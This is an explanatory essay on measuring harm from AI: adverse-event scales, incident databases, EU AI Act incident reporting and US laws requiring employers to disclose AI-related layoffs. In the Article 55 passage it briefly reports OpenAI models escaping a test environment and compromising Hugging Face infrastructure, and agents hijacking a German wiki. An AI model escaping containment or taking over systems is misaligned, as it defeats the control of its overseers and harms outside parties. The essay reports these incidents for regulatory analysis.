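Drug regulators face a similar problem when a doctor reports that a patient fell ill after taking a medicine. Since 1981 many have used a ten-question questionnaire by the Canadian pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues. It includes questions about whether the reaction came after the drug, eased when the patient stopped taking it, came back when they started again, or could have another explanation. Each answer can add or subtract points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, 1 to 4 a "possible" one, and 0 or less a "doubtful" one.

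The scale could be adapted for a person who developed delusions while using a chatbot. Suppose the delusions began after they started using it (2 points), grew worse as use increased (1 point), and were confirmed by a psychiatrist (1 point). If there is another likely cause, such as lost sleep or an earlier illness, the scale subtracts a point, and the total of 3 makes the chatbot a possible cause. If the psychiatrist rules out other causes, the scale adds 2 points instead, and the total of 6 makes it a probable one. Improvement after the person stopped would add another point. For a death, nobody can observe whether stopping would have helped, so the highest grade is very hard to reach.

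Grading reports this way is better than accepting or rejecting them all, because two assessors can see where they disagree. But the grades can't be added up into a count. Among a hundred "possible" cases, the chatbot might have caused 5 deaths or 60, and the scale doesn't estimate which. It also doesn't distinguish harms that would not have happened without the drug from harms that the drug only hastened. Drug regulators use reports mainly to decide which risks to study, then use designs like the two above to estimate how many people were affected.

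### Why one database entry can stand for 433,000 people

Two public databases collect reports of all kinds of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, usually links to news stories. Editors decide whether each story describes a new incident or one already in the database. The incidents monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to scan news articles, pick out those about harm from AI, and group those that seem to describe the same event.

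The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury or a violation of human rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes this definition and adds that the OECD calls an event that could have caused harm a "hazard". Because a series of events can be one incident, a single entry can cover any number of people. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Robodebt, in which 433,000 people had debts, and one for the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Counting these as two incidents doesn't show how many people were harmed.

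The databases therefore count events that somebody reported and an editor or a program accepted. A rising total may reflect more harm, more articles about AI, better software for finding the articles, or volunteers working through old cases. If AI causes 1,000 incidents every year and newspapers cover 5 percent of them in one year and 10 percent in the next, the entries double from 50 to 100 although only the coverage has changed. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* quotes a warning that "the scale and growth of incidents we are witnessing is already concerning". The growth may well be real, since far more people use AI than a few years ago, but a count of articles grouped into events can't establish it.

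Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population they can't fully observe by comparing two samples, and researchers could use the same method to estimate how many incidents the databases miss. If one list had 400 incidents, the other had 300, and 120 appeared on both, the second list would include 30 percent of the first. If it also included 30 percent of all incidents, the total would be 1,000. But both lists draw mainly on the news, so a widely covered incident is likely to be on both and an unreported one on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A second list from another source, such as hospital records or complaints to regulators, would make the method much more reliable.

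Incident databases are most useful for learning how AI goes wrong. A hospital planning to buy diagnostic software can read how similar software failed elsewhere, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the database contains 5 percent of the cases or 50.

### What the EU's reporting duty would count

Mandatory company reports would depend less on the press. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include cases where an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, and some systems that control access to public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The provider must report as soon as it establishes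 a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death.

The Commission's draft guidance applies a but-for test, under which an AI system's error is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. A patient who dies in March because of an error, and would otherwise have died that September, arguably suffered a different concrete harm, so the death would be reportable even though an annual but-for count would leave it out. The guidance also accepts indirect causes, such as software that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. It excludes harms that result from users' own unexpected errors.

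The guidance is less clear about how likely the causal link must be, so the number of reports could be very different from the number of people harmed. Suppose 100 patients die after software misses their cancer, and each would have had a 40 percent chance of survival with a correct diagnosis. The errors caused about 40 of the deaths. If providers must report only deaths that a correct diagnosis would more likely than not have prevented, they will report none. If a 40 percent chance is enough for a "reasonable likelihood", they will report all 100.

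The draft limits the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights to significant interference on a large scale. A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity qualifies, but a single wrongly refused loan probably does not, although the draft uses one to illustrate an indirect cause. A count of reports would therefore leave out isolated victims, and a single report could cover thousands of people. Tech Policy Press also published the criticism that the draft assumes a one-to-one link between a system and an incident, when several interacting AI systems may cause a harm together.

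Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may bind almost no one yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. These now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If an authority introduced a benefits model like the Dutch one before December 2027 and left it unchanged, incidents involving it could go unreported for years.

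A separate reporting duty, in Article 55, already applies to companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI has made at least one disclosure under this duty or something close to it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how OpenAI then disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has also filed a report about agents that hijacked a German wiki. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so this report would increase a count of incidents but not a count of victims.

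act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the reporting template for these models. Under the template, a company has 10 days to report a death if it reasonably suspects that its model was a cause, and 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could qualify. But the company seldom learns that a user has died unless a relative, a lawyer or a journalist contacts it, so the reports would come largely from cases that already reach the courts and the news.

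## What regulators can require employers to report

The EU's duty to report serious incidents does not cover ordinary job losses. In the United States, three states now make some employers disclose whether AI played a part in a layoff, and legislators in New York and in Congress have written bills that would require employers to report much more. All three states added the question to the notices that employers already had to file under Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Acts to warn staff and officials of large layoffs. The federal WARN Act applies to employers with at least 100 staff and requires 60 days' notice of a layoff of 50 or more people at one site, according to *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) by SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

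### New York: 750 notices, none citing AI

New York State's WARN Act covers employers with as few as 50 staff and layoffs of as few as 25 people, if they make up a third of the site. It requires 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a question about AI for the layoff notice form, and the state's Department of Labor added it that March. The National Law Review reports that employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, then name the technology. The legislature did not amend the Act, so there is no specific penalty for a wrong answer.

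In roughly the first year, New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* Nationally, employers publicly blamed AI for 4.5 percent of the job cuts they announced in 2025. The same share of New York's total would have been about 1,300 workers. In December 2026, Giella (2026) still gave the count as zero in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, but she wrote of "the year since" the change and may have been repeating the earlier figure.

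Giella suggests that either AI is not driving layoffs or employers are not reporting the reason accurately. The second explanation seems more likely because the question covers any automation that contributed to a layoff, including a machine that packs boxes. One would expect a few such cases among 750 notices. If 2 percent of employers had been willing to tick the box, there would have been about a 4 percent chance of no ticks from 162 of them.

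Some employers may not know what the question means. Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory, but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says the state has not made clear what counts or whether employers have to answer.

### California and Connecticut

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, requires more detail. It applies to workplaces that have employed 75 or more people in the past year and that plan to close, move at least 100 miles away or lay off 50 or more people within 30 days. These workplaces already had to give 60 days' notice. If an AI system or other automated technology caused the cuts "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs, the notice must now also give the number, occupations and location of the affected jobs, the tasks to be automated and the type of technology. It must carry the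 heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state's Employment Development Department will publish a summary of these notices and a quarterly total.

An employer that fails to give proper notice can be fined up to $500 a day. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, from an employment law firm, confirms that SB 951 did not change the existing penalties or size thresholds. The start date is less clear, because Giella gives July 2027 but the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) sets no date. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted.

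The causal test changed twice while the bill was before the legislature. An early version covered jobs eliminated "in whole or primarily" by technology and required 90 days' notice for cuts of 25 workers, according to the law firm Ogletree. By June the wording was "caused in whole", as Thomson Reuters (2026) reported, and the threshold had risen to 50 workers. The final version kept the 50-worker threshold but relaxed the causal test.

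Connecticut's rule is the simplest of the three. Since 1 October 2026, an employer that files a federal WARN notice with the state must also report whether the job cuts are "related to" its use of AI or another change in technology. The rule is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which includes no penalty for omitting the answer. Because the rule is tied to the federal notice, it applies only to employers with 100 or more staff.

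### Two bills that go beyond layoffs

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require a yearly report instead of an occasional notice. Every business that operates in the state and either employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded would report by 1 March on the previous calendar year. Businesses would have to estimate how many employees they displaced, or put on shorter hours, "due in full or in part to use of artificial intelligence" (New York State Senate, 2026). They would also estimate how many people they hired or gave longer hours because of AI, and how many previously filled positions they decided not to fill. They would also describe how they use AI.

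The Senate passed the bill by 38 votes to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35 (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Hochul had not acted on it by early September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). It was probably still awaiting her decision on 3 December, because Giella's list of state rules from that date does not include it. Its chances are hard to judge. In November, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be wrong (Clark, *Full list*, 2026).

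The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Secretary of Labor could extend the requirement to some private companies. The reports would cover layoffs "substantially due to the replacement or automation by artificial intelligence" of people's work, as well as hires, unfilled positions and retraining. The bill contains no penalty. Three members of the House introduced a version with the same causal wording on 19 June 2026, according to Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the legislation.

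### The same hundred posts under six wordings

The invented firm that lost 100 posts shows how much the wording matters. AI alone would have ended 20 of the posts, and another 30 ended only because AI and falling demand were both present. Either cause would have ended another 10, and falling demand alone ended the last 40. The table gives the number an honest and fully informed employer could report.

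| Rule | Causal test | Posts reported |
|---|---|---|
| California's bill in June 2026 | "caused in whole" | 20 |
| California's law | "in whole or in substantial part" | 50 or 60 |
| Federal bill | "substantially due to" | 20 to 60 |
| New York's bill | "in full or in part" | 60 |
| New York's layoff notice | Technology contributed | A tick against all 100 |
| Connecticut's layoff notice | "related to" | A yes for all 100 |

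The federal range is wide because "substantially" can mean "mainly" or "to an important degree". California's law requires an employer to file the extra details if AI caused the layoff in substantial part, but then to report the number of jobs "substantially due" to AI, so careful lawyers could disagree about what a client should file. None of the six is a but-for test, which would give 50. California could have used one by requiring employers to report how many of the jobs they would have kept without the technology.

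The bills have other gaps that would affect a total. Under the federal bill, a company that lays off a clerk in March reports the layoff for the first quarter. It could then count the same job again in the second quarter, as a position that was occupied in the prior quarter and that it has decided not to fill. New York's bill does not limit the estimates to employees in New York, so a multinational with one office in Manhattan might report the people it displaced worldwide while a competitor reported only those in the state.

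Both bills also leave out recruits planned for new posts, because they count an unfilled position only if somebody used to hold it. The 15 graduates the invented firm had meant to hire would therefore not be counted.

### How Washington tested for import competition

American officials have tried before to pick out one cause of job loss from several. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that began in 1962, paid for retraining and extended income support for workers who lost their jobs to imports. At first, workers qualified only if imports were the major cause of their job losses and tariff cuts were the major cause of the imports. No group of workers met this test until 1969. The Trade Act of 1974 loosened it to require only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the losses, which the act defined as "a cause which is important but not necessarily more important than any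 other cause".

The Department of Labor, not the employer, decided whether the test was met. After workers, unions, companies or state officials petitioned the department, an investigator checked whether the firm's sales or output had fallen while imports of competing products rose. Investigators could also survey the firm's customers to ask whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. They could collect this evidence within the few weeks the law allowed, without relying on anyone's account of a manager's motives.

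Even so, approval depended partly on which investigator handled the petition. Petitions went to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved many more than others, so similar groups of workers got different decisions. Trained officials with access to company records, applying one legal definition, still differed in what they counted as an important cause. The economist Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study of the programme compared these groups and estimated that approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years. An earlier evaluation for the Department of Labor, published in 2012, had found that participants earned less than similar unemployed workers over the first four years.

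The number of workers certified did not measure jobs lost to trade, because each approval covered a whole group, including people the firm would have dismissed anyway. The count also left out workers for whom nobody had petitioned. The authority to approve new groups expired in 2022.

For its Mass Layoff Statistics, published from the mid-1990s to 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics started instead from unemployment claims. When at least 50 people claimed benefits against the same employer within five weeks, state staff telephoned the employer to ask why the layoff had happened and whether it would last more than a month. The program recorded one reason for each layoff, such as weak demand, the end of a contract or bankruptcy. Automation was on the list, but employers hardly ever chose it. That could mean that machines rarely caused mass layoffs, or that employers preferred to cite weak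 demand, as New York's employers perhaps do now.

In 2004, when people were worried about work moving abroad, the Bureau began asking employers whether they had moved work from the site to another of their own sites or to a contractor, and whether the new location was outside the United States. Employers reported that 4,633 people lost their jobs when work moved abroad in the first quarter of that year, about 2 percent of the workers covered. The figure left out small layoffs and jobs that companies created abroad without cutting any at home, and Congress's auditors concluded that year that government data gave limited insight into offshoring. But these questions about events were easier to answer than questions about causes, since a manager knows whether the work moved.

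Congress's budget cuts ended the series in 2013. If it had continued, researchers studying AI would now have about three decades of comparable records, most of them from before ChatGPT.

### Why employers might say no, or yes

Workers had a reason to claim that they had lost their jobs to imports, because approval brought money, and investigators checked for weak claims. The notices about AI have no such arrangement. An employer that answers yes gains nothing from the state and may upset its remaining staff, start a dispute with a union or attract reporters. In California it must also fill in more of the form. An employer that answers no is at risk only if someone can prove that AI was a substantial cause. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) pointed to employers' likely reluctance two months before New York added its box.

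Some employers have an incentive to attribute layoffs to AI when they address investors, which is why some people suspect AI washing. The same company could credit AI in a call with shareholders and leave the AI box empty on its layoff notice. Regulators could write to every company whose notice contradicts its public statements.

How much employers can gain or lose from their answers depends on who sees them. New York's bill would have the state publish only aggregate figures by sector, region and business size, so the public could not credit or blame individual companies. The federal bill would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish the data behind its reports, and would provide confidentiality only to private companies. Publicly traded companies could therefore expect investors, unions and journalists to read their answers.

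New York's bill would penalize businesses more for failing to report than for reporting inaccurately. A business that files nothing could owe $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year, but it would have 90 days to correct the violation before paying. A business that files on time and estimates zero has reported, and the bill sets no penalty for a careless estimate.

### What a layoff notice cannot include

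New York's notices covered nearly 28,300 workers in about a year. The state has roughly 6 percent of the country's jobs, so if it had the same share of the country's layoffs, more than a million people there lost their jobs in that time. Perhaps 2 or 3 percent of them appeared in a notice. Even if every employer had filled in its notice honestly, the state would have learned nothing about the rest.

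Employers can also stay below the thresholds. In California, two rounds of 49 layoffs five weeks apart do not count as a mass layoff, because the state counts layoffs over 30 days, although the federal Act adds some smaller cuts together over 90 days. California also counts only employees who have worked for the employer for at least six of the past 12 months. A firm that dismissed 45 long-serving staff and 20 recently hired graduates would not have to file, because only the 45 would count. This exclusion matters because the best evidence of harm from AI concerns people at the start of their careers.

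Layoff notices also don't record jobs that employers cut after someone resigns, or jobs they never create. An earlier version of California's SB 951 would have required employers to give notice when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they would have had to name the companies that made or sold the AI and state whether they had created other jobs instead.

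The final law replaced the notice with a single report, due from the Employment Development Department by 1 January 2028. The report must include "one or more" of four items, which range from recommendations for a public notice of hiring stops to a summary of existing research. The Department could therefore comply without collecting any new data from employers. The law defines the harm as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation caused "in whole or in part" by the employer's use of AI. A later legislature could build on this definition, although it excludes temporary freezes, even one that lasts three years.

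### Cost and ambiguity

George Borrello, a Republican state senator, made the main objections to New York's bill in the Senate. He called the $500 fine onerous and doubted that a business could tell when AI had affected a job. He wondered whether using ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone would count. Under the current bill it probably would not, because the person never worked for him and no filled position became vacant. His question is fair, because freelance designers lose work to AI this way and the bill would not cover it.

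Maurer's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* (2025) already described identifying AI-related layoffs as a concern when New York planned only to add a question to its notices. In *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, the CHRO Association, a group of chief human resources officers, objects that the bill would cover nearly every large employer with operations in the state. The bill would also cover a 51-person wholesaler with no human resources department.

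The costs to government are small by comparison. California's Employment Development Department expected to spend $1.8 million initially and at least $400,000 a year on an earlier, more demanding version of SB 951, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable estimate for employers. Most of their expense would come from working out why each job ended rather than from filling in the form.

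Supporters reply that the state cannot plan retraining without regular data. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors and several unions argue that a yearly dataset would show where AI is displacing workers and where it is creating jobs. The executive director of Upstate United, which lobbies for employers in upstate New York, also supported the bill, calling it thoughtful to collect information before writing broader rules. In support of the federal bill, Sen. Warner's office (2025) quotes Hawley's warning that experts expect AI could push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within five years.

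This reply addresses whether data are needed but not Borrello's doubt. A yearly dataset made of guesses would not be informative. The trend might still mean something if every employer guessed the same way each year, but managers change, and so does what people call AI.

Borrello suggested that the Department of Labor could run a survey. The federal bill would similarly let the Secretary of Labor add the questions to an existing survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau. Surveying a sample of firms would spare most small ones from having to report. Statistical agencies also have to keep individual answers confidential, which gives employers less reason to deny or to boast.

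### Facts that employers can report and officials can check

Regulators could reduce the ambiguity by collecting facts about what happened and leaving the cause to analysts, as the Bureau did with work moved abroad. Employers would report how many staff they have in each occupation, how many they had planned to hire, and the month they first used AI for that occupation's work. A company can find the invoice for a customer-service program it bought in April, but its explanation of why the team shrank is a matter of opinion. New York's bill comes close to this approach because it would collect the aims and frequency of AI use, but it does not mention the start date. Start dates would be unclear where staff started using chatbots on their own, and companies would want their hiring plans kept secret.

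Much of the staffing data already exists, because employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. Most states, unlike Alaska, do not record occupations in these files. Adding an occupation code would let officials follow what happened after a notice. Suppose an insurer reports that AI will replace 200 claims handlers, and over the next year its payroll shows 120 new claims handlers in another state. If the states shared their records, officials could learn that software took over the work of at most 80 people, without asking about motives. The shared records would also show whether the 200 found other work and at what pay.

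Where regulators still want employers to give a reason, they could accept more than one. The invented firm would report 20 posts under AI alone, 40 under both AI and falling demand, and 40 under falling demand alone. Readers could then see that AI played a part in 60 posts, and that it is unresolved whether to attribute 40 of those to AI or to falling demand. The totals for AI (60) and falling demand (80) would both include the 40 shared posts, so the publishing agency would have to warn readers not to add them together.

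Audits would correct for employers who deny that AI played a part. Suppose a state receives 1,000 notices in a year, of which 50 cite AI. Its auditors examine all 50 and confirm 40. They also examine 95 of the other 950, chosen at random, and find that AI played a part in 10. That rate suggests about 100 cases among the 950, for a total of about 140. Because the sample is small, the true total could be anywhere from about 95 to 215, but even 95 is almost twice the 50 that employers reported. Employers would probably also answer more carefully if they knew that an auditor might ask for their purchase records.

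Auditors would need a precise definition, but Hyman's investigators show that a definition alone is not enough. A state could have two auditors independently review some of the same files and publish how often they agree.

Connecticut may be the first to choose between such methods. Its new law also requires an institute at the University of Connecticut to assess how the state could track AI-related layoffs and what other data its agencies should collect. The institute's report is due by 1 January 2027, three months after employers began answering the state's question.
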